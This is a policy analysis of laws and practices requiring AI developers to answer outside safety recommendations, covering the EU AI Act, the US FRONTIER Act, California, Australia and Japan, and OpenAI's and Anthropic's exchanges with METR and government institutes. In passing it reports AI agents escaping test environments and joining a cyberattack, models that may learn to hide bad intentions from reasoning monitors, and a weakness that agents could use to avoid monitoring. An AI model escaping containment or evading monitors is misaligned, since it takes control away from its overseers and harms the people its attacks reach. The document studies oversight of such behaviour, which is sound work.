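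The possible fine is large enough to change a developer's decision. In the earlier example, a developer refused to spend $4 million on monitoring because a vague refusal cost it only $1.1 million on average, which is $2.9 million less. If its yearly turnover is $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million, and monitoring becomes the cheaper option once the chance of that fine exceeds 2.9/600, or about 0.5%. If the Commission imposed only a tenth of the maximum, the threshold would still be only about 5%.

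### How an explanation can become a binding promise

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. This is the developer's best opportunity to propose an alternative. Suppose the AI Office has evaluated one of OpenAI's models and wants the company to keep production safeguards on during every cyber test. OpenAI could offer its chain-of-thought monitors instead, as in the earlier example. If the Commission finds the offer good enough, it can make the promise binding and close the matter. Lawfare compares this with EU competition law, in which companies offer to change their conduct to end a case.

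If OpenAI later switched the monitors off, the Commission could reopen proceedings and fine the company. The American nuclear safety board had no such power over the promises the Department of Energy made when it refused the tritium recommendation. Binding commitments therefore suit a developer that has a better idea than the regulator and is willing to be held to it. But the AI Office can skip the dialogue, so the developer isn't guaranteed a chance to offer commitments at this stage.

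Oddly, Article 93 lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright, but does not mention the safety duties in Article 55. The Commission must evaluate a model before requesting a safety improvement, but not before requesting the model's withdrawal, so under the article as written it can request a withdrawal more quickly. A court would probably object to a withdrawal if an improvement would have been enough, so in practice the Commission may prefer to negotiate or to seek a fine for breach of Article 55.

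The procedural rules let the Commission take interim measures before formal proceedings begin, such as keeping a model off the EU market. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act.

### Whether the Act covers internal tests

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers therefore dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents of summer 2026. The Hugging Face attack is a hard case for the Commission because an unreleased prototype played a part in it.

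A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission will not apply the AI Act's rules during the test phase, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. On this reading, a developer could ignore advice about a leaking test environment, and the Act would not apply until a model escaped and affected that market.

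A better argument for acting earlier rests on Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from development, as well as from release and use. A company could hardly do that while ignoring its own test environments. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people familiar with the Commission's plans said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But a court would have to reconcile this duty with the exemption, and it might decide that the duty starts only when a particular model is released.

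### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission sent its first requests for information in late August. On 1 September it confirmed that they had gone to more than 30 companies and concerned safety and copyright, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*. Probably fewer companies were asked about safety. Mondaq says that the companies contacted were those that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office, and that the safety questions were separate. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, writes that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions on Article 55.

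By October the Commission was reviewing the replies, and the scientific panel met on 9 October. A month later Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had occurred in Europe. Bloomberg dates the questions about the incidents to October, so there may have been more than one round. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* says the replies arrived on 24 November.

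In early December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced a fine, a requested measure or a binding commitment.

Four months is too short to judge the Act, especially since its procedural rules took effect only in August. The companies did reply, which is better than what California's attorney general says he got from OpenAI. But a quick reply to a question is weak evidence that a developer would accept an expensive measure, and the Commission has not yet publicly tested whether one would.

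### What stays confidential

The Commission has not published the names of the companies it questioned in August, the questions or the replies. Its procedural rules protect business secrets and other confidential information. If the Commission proposes a fine, the developer can see the documents cited against it, with confidential parts removed. A few approved outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can usually see the whole file. Evaluators, customers and the public have no such right. The Code asks signatories to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and signatories may remove sensitive details.

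Keeping these explanations confidential is defensible. Comply-or-explain duties in company law need public explanations because shareholders have to judge them. The Commission can judge an explanation itself, demand the evidence behind it and impose a fine, so it does not depend on public scrutiny. Developers may also be more candid in private, because they will probably have lawyers write any explanation they expect to be published. Confidentiality also keeps details of weak safeguards from attackers and protects developers whose reasons are sound but unpopular.

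The Commission depends on outsiders more than its legal powers suggest. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen admitted the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that she said companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. An evaluator who could read a developer's reply might notice that it misdescribed a test. A company that builds on the model could make a better complaint if it knew which recommendations the developer had refused. National regulators can ask the AI Office to request information for them, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but they must already know what to ask for.

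Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the Commission is using its powers. Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and a formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic could add to the tension. If the Commission accepted a poor explanation to avoid a dispute, outsiders might never find out. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups were already urging EU leaders in November to support full enforcement. A developer that expects political caution will assume a low chance of a penalty (b in the inequality), however large the maximum fine is.

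The case for secrecy is convincing for technical details but not for the existence of a disagreement. The Commission could publish both sides' main reasons and the outcome without the technical details. The Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to publish their replies to auditors. The Commission's procedural rules let it require companies to prepare non-confidential versions of the documents they submit in formal proceedings, so developers would do much of the editing.

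## Laws and bills outside the European Union

Outside the European Union, the closest thing to a duty to answer safety recommendations about frontier AI is probably in the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to tell an independent verifier within 14 days what they were doing about its recommendations. California's law, already in force, mainly requires developers to publish their own safety policies and follow them.

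The table compares the main laws and proposals. A dash means that there is no required reply to publish.

| Law or proposal | Can an outsider recommend a measure? | Must the developer reply? | Is the reply public? | What follows a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | No procedure for it | No | – | Nothing |
| California SB 813 (enacted) | A verifier can, if a developer hires one | No | – | Nothing under this law |
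| FRONTIER Act, verifier (bill) | Yes, at least every six months | Yes, within 14 days | Not required | The verifier's opinion goes to the Commerce Department; no automatic fine |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit (bill) | Yes | No | – | Nothing automatic |
| California's expert panel (proposal) | Licensed auditors would test models | Undecided | Undecided | The state could order an emergency shutdown |
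| Australia's planned law | Independent evaluators would examine models | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act (in force) | Yes, the government can give advice | No, but companies must cooperate in general | – | No penalty |

### Reasons for changes, but not for refusals

California's SB 53 puts its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must describe in their published frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, but they do not have to publish the evaluators' recommendations.

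The law requires reasons only when a large developer materially changes its framework, in which case the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is useful against developers that quietly drop commitments, but it doesn't cover refusals to make new ones. Suppose METR advises a company to monitor its internal agents continuously. If the company adds this to its framework, it may have to justify the change publicly. If it refuses, its framework stays the same and it doesn't have to explain the refusal.

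Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents. Large developers also send it summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The office therefore learns about some problems that customers never see, but the law gives it no procedure for recommending a remedy and requiring the developer to respond.

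SB 53 could still make voluntary answers more honest. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a company publicly rejected METR's advice by claiming that it already monitored every agent, and knew this was false, it would risk a fine of up to $1 million. A statement like "We take monitoring seriously" probably wouldn't violate the law, because it is too vague to be false.

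### Verifiers that nobody has to hire

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about the people who examine AI systems. One of them, SB 813, began as a much more ambitious bill. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify models as safe and to revoke the certification of any model that no longer met their requirements. In a lawsuit over injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

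That version would have given recommendations considerable force, because a developer that rejected a certifier's advice could have lost its certificate and, with it, an advantage in court. Legislators removed both the certificates and the presumption. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", and specifies that no developer has to hire one. Approved verifiers must report every year on their own methods, funding and conflicts of interest, but not on what developers did with their findings.

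The companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* describes a 2025 version of the bill, under which an auditor had to give its report to the company it had audited. That requirement did not oblige the company to respond to the findings.

New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027 and, like SB 53, relies on safety frameworks that developers write themselves. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. IAPP's *A view from DC* calls independent audits the main difference between the Illinois law and those of California and New York. An auditor with access to internal records could notice a leaking test environment and suggest a repair, but the audit duty ends when the auditor delivers the report unless the law also requires the company to respond.

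### The FRONTIER Act's reply duty

The federal bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broad discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. The draft already included licensed verifiers and, according to ArcaMax, fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking its safety requirements. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, they and four colleagues introduced the provisions on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it in September as pending before a House committee. If enacted, it would be binding, unlike the voluntary White House accord of the same month.

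The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires "very large" developers to reply to safety recommendations. These are developers that have had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Each must retain a licensed verifier and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The verifier also examines risks from the developer's internal use of its AI.

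At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the developer and to a new official in the Commerce Department, the Under Secretary for AI Security. The report lists any weaknesses and the "corrective actions" that the verifier recommends. A fixed sequence then begins:

- Within 14 days, the developer must describe to the verifier the "actions that it has taken or intends to take to implement the corrective actions".
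- Within seven days of receiving that description, the verifier must give a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
- Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes the verifier's opinion.

If new information invalidates an earlier finding, the verifier has seven days to send a supplemental report, and the developer has seven days to reply.

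These periods suit AI far better than the 60 or 90 days common elsewhere. If a developer releases a model every 60 days, the earlier formula gives a 23% chance (14/60) that it will release the next one before a 14-day deadline expires, compared with 100% for a 60-day deadline. Two weeks is very little time for an experiment, but a developer could describe the experiment as an action it "intends to take", and the verifier could decide whether that was enough for the time being.

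The reply duty is worded on the assumption that the developer will act. It does not mention reasons for refusing, which would be central to a reply under comply or explain. But the verifier can accept a remedy other than its own, because its opinion concerns whether the developer's actions are adequate. In the earlier example, OpenAI could decline to keep production safeguards on during cyber tests and offer its monitors instead. A developer that thought the risk was imaginary would be in a more awkward position, because it could add its reasons to the reply but the verifier would still have to judge its actions.

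### What a refusal would cost

A very large developer that does not reply can be fined up to $1 million a day. If it missed the deadline by a week, it could owe $7 million, more than the $4 million that monitoring cost in the earlier example. If it replied on time that it intended to do nothing, it might owe no fine, because the bill does not list rejecting a corrective action as a violation. A court could decide that such a reply said too little to count, but the bill sets no minimum content beyond the description of actions.

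This could change under a clause that requires the Under Secretary to write rules that include "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". Only verifiers need a licence of this kind, so the clause may be about verifiers that do poor work. But elsewhere in the bill, corrective action usually means something the developer should do. An ambitious Under Secretary could read the clause as permission to make some recommendations compulsory, and a developer would almost certainly challenge that in court.

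The bill is better than DORA at detecting when a developer hasn't kept its commitments. If the verifier concludes that something in the developer's summary to the Under Secretary has become inaccurate, it would have to file a supplemental report within seven days. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to check whether the developer has carried out corrective actions. DORA's lead overseers can demand similar progress reports, but the American verifier would have to report inaccuracies without being asked.

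The sufficiency test is more troubling because the bill treats risk reduction as "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $20 billion and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $10 billion. The model would pass even if a $4 million safeguard could halve the risk and so prevent $5 billion of expected damage. The developer could therefore refuse the safeguard and still receive a favourable opinion. A better test would also depend on whether the developer had turned down a measure whose benefits clearly exceeded its cost.

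The developer selects and pays the verifier, so a verifier that criticises too much may lose a client. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs" (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). But a verifier can also lose its licence if a model it verified is inadequately protected. It can keep the licence by showing that it had recommended adequate corrective actions and that the failure occurred because the developer did not carry them out. This encourages honest warnings, but it also encourages a cautious verifier to recommend everything it can think of. A developer that received 80 recommendations would struggle to answer each one properly in 14 days.

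The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the verifier's report within 30 days, but not its own reply or the verifier's opinion of that reply. Readers could learn that a verifier wanted better monitoring without learning whether the company agreed. The reply and the opinion should both exist by the time the report is published, so Congress could require redacted copies of them too without adding a new deadline.

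Even the Under Secretary might not automatically see the full reply to a regular assessment. The summary sent on day 30 must include the verifier's opinion of the developer's actions, but the bill doesn't list the original description of those actions among the summary's required contents. The Under Secretary could fix this by regulation.

### Audits without an answer

The bill's annual audit covers more companies, including developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own framework. The audit report must include "any recommendations for how the developer can improve its policies and processes" for complying with the framework. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, but it does not have to answer the recommendations.

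The auditor must also describe any material departure from the developer's framework and explain the reasons. This resembles comply or explain, except that the auditor writes the explanation and the developer writes the standard. The bill limits the developer's control over the standard by letting the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer could not avoid a required subject by leaving it out.

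### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that finds such a risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable on a new finding. Penalties for violations can reach $10 million a day, and a person who deliberately violates an order can go to prison for up to ten years.

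The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too close. The order would have to describe any corrective action that could remove the danger. Anthropic would have benefited from these rules in June 2026, when the government issued its directive about Fable 5 without detailing the security concern. The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, though the government might argue that an export control served a different purpose.

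Most refusals would fall far short of the bill's threshold of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The bill covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, such as the Hugging Face attack, but the Secretary would still have had to show a risk of damage on that scale. The bill provides a fine for developers that don't respond and an emergency order for catastrophic risks, but no clear penalty for a developer that responds and refuses to fix a serious but less urgent weakness.

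### Who would make the recommendations

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing their own requirements that developers disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that a broader clause in the earlier draft could also displace all three laws.

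State attorneys general could still choose to receive verifiers' reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules. But auditors appointed under state law could no longer examine an unwilling developer's catastrophic risks.

A single federal system would spare developers contradictory advice. For example, an auditor in Illinois might want production safeguards on during every cyber test, while one in California might want them off to measure what the model can do. A federal office would also keep the few qualified examiners together, as a lead overseer does, and could more easily see classified evidence about cyberattacks and weapons.

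The federal recommendations might arrive late or not at all. The bill sets no later start date for its ban on state rules, but the duty to retain a verifier begins only after the Under Secretary has licensed one. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 30 June. If the first licence were issued that day, developers could wait until 30 June 2028 to retain a verifier, and the first six-monthly report might not arrive until December 2028. States would have had to stop requiring audits in January 2027, almost two years before that report. Federal compliance audits would start by January 2028, but developers would not have to respond to them. A simple amendment could keep state audit laws in force until the first federal verifiers had begun work.

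*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes starting with government examiners, because ARI thinks no healthy market for private verifiers exists yet. Private verifiers could join later, and the government would assign some of them. A developer that complied with federal rules would also satisfy equivalent or weaker state rules, but states could demand more.

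ARI also proposes pausing development or deployment while a safeguard's adequacy is in dispute. This would prevent a developer from releasing a model during the dispute, but if the pause were long, a developer with a better idea might drop it to avoid the delay. ARI's proposal would work best if the pause applied only to the most serious disputes and an examiner had to settle them within days.

### A FINRA for AI

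Some proposals would give the job to an industry standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA.

Such a body is attractive for AI because it could turn a recommendation to one company into a rule for all its members. If an inspector found that OpenAI's test environment was not fully isolated, the body could require every frontier developer to isolate its own, so OpenAI would not bear a cost that its competitors avoided. The body could also pay engineers more than a government department can and revise its rules faster than a legislature can.

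One weakness of the comparison with finance is that FINRA supervises more than 3,000 firms, so no single firm can easily dominate it. A body for frontier developers might have only five or six important members, which would provide most of its money and nearly all of its expertise. These members could agree on rules that suited them all. A government agency would therefore need the power to reject weak rules, add missing ones and review the body's decisions to accept a member's explanation.

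### California's proposed shutdown power

On 18 November 2026 Newsom published recommendations from a panel of four experts that he had convened after the summer's cyberattacks. One proposal would let state officials order the immediate shutdown of an AI system they consider dangerous. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the power would apply when companies refuse to contain systems that go wrong.

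A refusal implies that somebody has first asked the company to act, so this could become a recommendation that the state can enforce itself if the company refuses. For example, officials might learn that AI agents are attacking a hospital and ask the developer to disconnect them. If the developer refused, the state would switch them off. That makes sense in an emergency, but legislators would have to decide who may make the request, how quickly the company must answer, and whether officials must consider its reasons for refusing. Its engineers might, for instance, be using the same system to trace the attack.

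The power to shut down a model would be less useful against a developer that declined to improve its monitoring over the next six months. Officials would probably not shut down a model used by millions of people for that, and the developer would know it, so a smaller penalty would be more believable.

The panel also wants the state to license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or technical ability. It suggests that officials might assign auditors to developers, which would weaken the pressure that Saurous described, because an auditor would no longer depend on the company for its next job. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days, and would have to show that they could shut their models down. Requiring companies to answer the auditor's recommendations would be a small further step.

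Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reports and shutdown authority. If the FRONTIER Act passed first, it could block much of the plan for auditors. It might not block the shutdown power, because ordering a shutdown is different from requiring disclosure, an audit or an incident report. A court would have to decide whether the shutdown power still conflicted with the federal emergency procedure.

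### Suing after the harm

California's November lawsuit against OpenAI alleges public nuisance and unfair competition. It relies on general laws, so no regulator had to make a recommendation first. If the state wins, a court could order OpenAI to change its conduct as well as pay. The Unfair Competition Law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend heavily on how the court counted violations.

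Liability can give a company a reason to answer a recommendation even when no law requires it to. If an evaluator had warned OpenAI about its test environment in the spring, the state could use the warning to argue that the company knew of the danger. A well-reasoned refusal would help the company defend itself, while silence would look bad. SB 813 supports this use of evidence to some extent. When a plaintiff claims that an AI system caused harm, an audit performed to a standard identified under that law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

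The same prospect may discourage companies from asking for advice. A developer's lawyers may prefer that an evaluator give its warnings by phone, or not look too closely. A law that required outside evaluations would rule out the second option. Legislators could also require recommendations to be in writing, so that a company could not keep the most embarrassing ones off the record.

Lawsuits are slow and come after someone has been harmed. The plaintiff must also prove that the company acted unlawfully, which can be difficult when the industry has no settled standards. But lawsuits do not require a new agency, and they cover harm that no evaluator predicted. The FRONTIER Act would leave generally applicable state laws in place, so similar suits could continue even if states lost the power to require audits.

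### Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom

Australia's government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate for frontier AI and propose a new regulator. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six planned duties, including managing serious risks, publishing safety frameworks, reporting incidents rapidly and allowing independent evaluations. Companies would also have to respond to updated standards and rules, but these are general requirements, and nothing announced so far would require a developer to respond to an evaluator who had examined its models.

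The Australian government has not published a draft law, a starting date or a definition of a frontier company, so it could still add a duty to follow safety recommendations or explain a refusal. The new regulator would enforce the rules, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. The institute could therefore write the recommendations and judge the replies, while the regulator could penalise a developer that did not reply.

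One of the 18 recommendations in the government's Rapid Review of the Medicare breach is to explore protections for companies that disclose incidents and vulnerabilities. These would be similar to existing "limited use" rules, which restrict how officials can use voluntarily disclosed information against a company in enforcement. With such protection, a developer could be more candid in its explanation, for example by admitting that a safeguard had failed in testing, with less risk that the admission would be used to prosecute it. The protection should not cover false statements, or a company could lie in its explanation without penalty. The government has not announced how the protection would work.

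Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 lets the government investigate cases in which the improper development or use of AI has infringed people's rights, and then give companies guidance and advice. Companies must cooperate with the government's measures, but the Act contains no deadline for a reply, no duty to explain a refusal and no penalty.

When Japan's bill was before parliament, press reports suggested that the government would publicly name companies that behaved badly. The Act does not expressly provide for this, but it allows "other necessary measures" after an investigation, and officials might argue that these include naming companies. However, Japan's general law on administrative procedure forbids officials from treating a company unfavourably because it did not follow their guidance. A company named purely for declining advice could reasonably argue that naming it broke this rule.

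The British government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by autumn 2026. AISI can test models and recommend changes, but it needs the company's agreement for access and has no statutory power to demand a reply.

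## How developers answer outside recommendations without a legal duty

OpenAI and Anthropic often act on outside recommendations that no law requires them to answer, especially when the change takes little time or money. They rarely publish their reasons for refusing one. The best-documented cases all involve these two companies, so they are weak evidence about developers that let in fewer outsiders.

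### OpenAI's open-weight model

The fullest published exchange concerns gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released on 5 August 2025. Before releasing it, OpenAI retrained copies to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to learn what a malicious user could achieve. OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method.

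METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI had limited the recommendations in advance to ones that concerned the tests of dangerous capabilities and that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR's review did not cover whether to release the weights at all.

OpenAI told METR which recommendations it had adopted and why it had declined the others. It also published a shorter answer on the day of the release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company received 22 recommendations from all the reviewers and acted on 11. It gives reasons for declining three urgent ones, but not for declining the other eight. For example, a reviewer wanted OpenAI to stop relying on ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can correct faulty laboratory procedures, because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI replied that ProtocolQA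 gave a warning signal that its other tests did not. An expert could check this claim by comparing the tests. OpenAI also declined to rerun every test with a stronger setup, for the vaguer reason that it expected limited gains.

OpenAI and METR also disagreed about whether OpenAI had carried out one of the urgent recommendations. METR had asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as "High" risk. OpenAI listed this as implemented, but METR considered it only partly addressed because the company had not published the criteria. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had internal thresholds for biological and chemical risks but did not reveal them. The disagreement probably explains why METR says OpenAI claimed to have adopted nine of its 17 recommendations, while METR's table adds up to eight.

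METR published its assessment 79 days after the release, when the weights were already public. Until then, anyone who wanted to know whether OpenAI had followed the advice had to rely on OpenAI's description.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has let METR review drafts of the reports in which it argues that the risks from its models are low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), conducted from 20 August to 28 October, examined whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might autonomously take harmful actions that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR agreed that the risk was low but found flaws in the argument. An earlier version of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. After Anthropic revised its report, the final version listed three significant and nine minor issues, some of them new.

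The most useful exchange was about training. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to hide them, which makes monitors that read its reasoning less reliable. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put a negligible amount of this pressure on the model's reasoning. METR did not know the right answer, but its request for details led Anthropic to look again. Anthropic found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of the report.

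METR's review contains nine recommendations. Anthropic adopted one before publication by summarising some of the information it had redacted. Another was to avoid unnecessary pressure on models' reasoning, and METR found the steps Anthropic suggested for future models promising. The review records no answer to the other seven.

One of those seven recommendations was to put more effort into documenting incidents and to share them with reviewers. Anthropic discovered its own models' break-ins nine months later. METR's advice was about making risk reports more convincing, so following it might not have exposed the break-ins sooner. Still, an answer to the recommendation would have shown whether Anthropic had a system for finding such incidents.

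The reviews continued in 2026. METR (2026) examined two versions of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to resemble the March one. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate and agreed with the claim only because of other evidence. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

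METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) took account of the changes Anthropic planned and raised no further objection to how the report presented its evidence. But it still recommended a larger survey, different framing, more detailed answer options and other sources of evidence. A better survey would take Anthropic more work than correcting the miscount, which it could do by editing a paragraph.

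### Weaknesses reported to OpenAI

In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) acknowledges that an attacker could have exploited them together. OpenAI repaired them within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. AISI, the British institute, sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI changed its policies, engineering and model training in response, but it is unclear how many of the reports led to a repair.

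These results come from OpenAI's own account. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI access to non-public tools and details of their safeguards, but refers readers to the companies for further information. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to act quickly on ChatGPT Agent, because an attacker could have impersonated its customers.

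From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitored its own agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to avoid monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings, while the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this.

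The investigation of the Hugging Face attack doesn't fill this gap, because it did not cover OpenAI's plans for repairs.

### How many received an answer

The table sorts the recommendations by outcome. Each reported weakness counts as a recommendation to fix it, and OpenAI's disputed risk criteria appear as partly adopted.

| Exchange | Adopted | Partly adopted | Declined, reasons published | Declined, reasons not published | Outcome unclear |
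|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight model | 10 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Anthropic's 2026 research-automation report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| CAISI's reports to OpenAI | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AISI's reports to OpenAI | ? | ? | ? | ? | At least 13 |
| METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring | ? | ? | ? | ? | Number not published |

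Excluding the last row, the table covers at least 50 recommendations, and the outcome of at least 24 is unclear. Of the 26 with a known outcome, the companies adopted 15 at least in part and declined 11, publishing reasons for three of the refusals. None is listed as ignored, but some of those with unclear outcomes may have been, since outsiders cannot distinguish a private refusal from silence.

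The true share of unclear outcomes is probably higher, because somebody chose to publish these exchanges, and a company has more reason to publicise a repair than a refusal. All 11 known refusals come from a single review, so they do not show how often developers refuse in general.

### Evaluators inside the companies

After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders much better access. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer and use its internal systems. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

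The negotiations were difficult. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Under the terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but says it cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

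Anthropic gives its other evaluators less freedom. It plans three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice.
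- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and error.
- **Transluce** will assess the quality of OpenAI's own tests for misbehaviour.
- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Critics quickly pointed out that this was less than Altman had promised. In September he had spoken of "employee-like access", but the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and some can speak only to approved staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't approved approaches Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to reveal that managers had rejected a safety measure would probably not use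 that route. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected the relationships to deepen. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the assessors' teams.

Neither company's terms, as reported, require it to publish an answer to the evaluators' recommendations. The terms mainly settle what evaluators may see and publish. One of Apollo's conditions comes closer to requiring an answer. Apollo can publish something it learned from staff only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, but OpenAI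 does not have to give a reason. The condition covers facts about OpenAI's conduct, not recommendations.

### The White House accord

Donald Trump presented a one-page accord to technology executives on 29 September and called it "morally binding". CNBC (2026) reports that the voluntary accord encourages companies to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The reported terms do not require companies to respond publicly to the auditor's findings. A company could therefore hire an auditor, reject all of its advice in private and still say it had followed the accord.

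The accord may have had some effect. OpenAI said its November programme supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Altman had made his more ambitious promise 17 days before the accord, and California sued OpenAI on the day the programme was announced, so it is hard to know which pressure mattered most.

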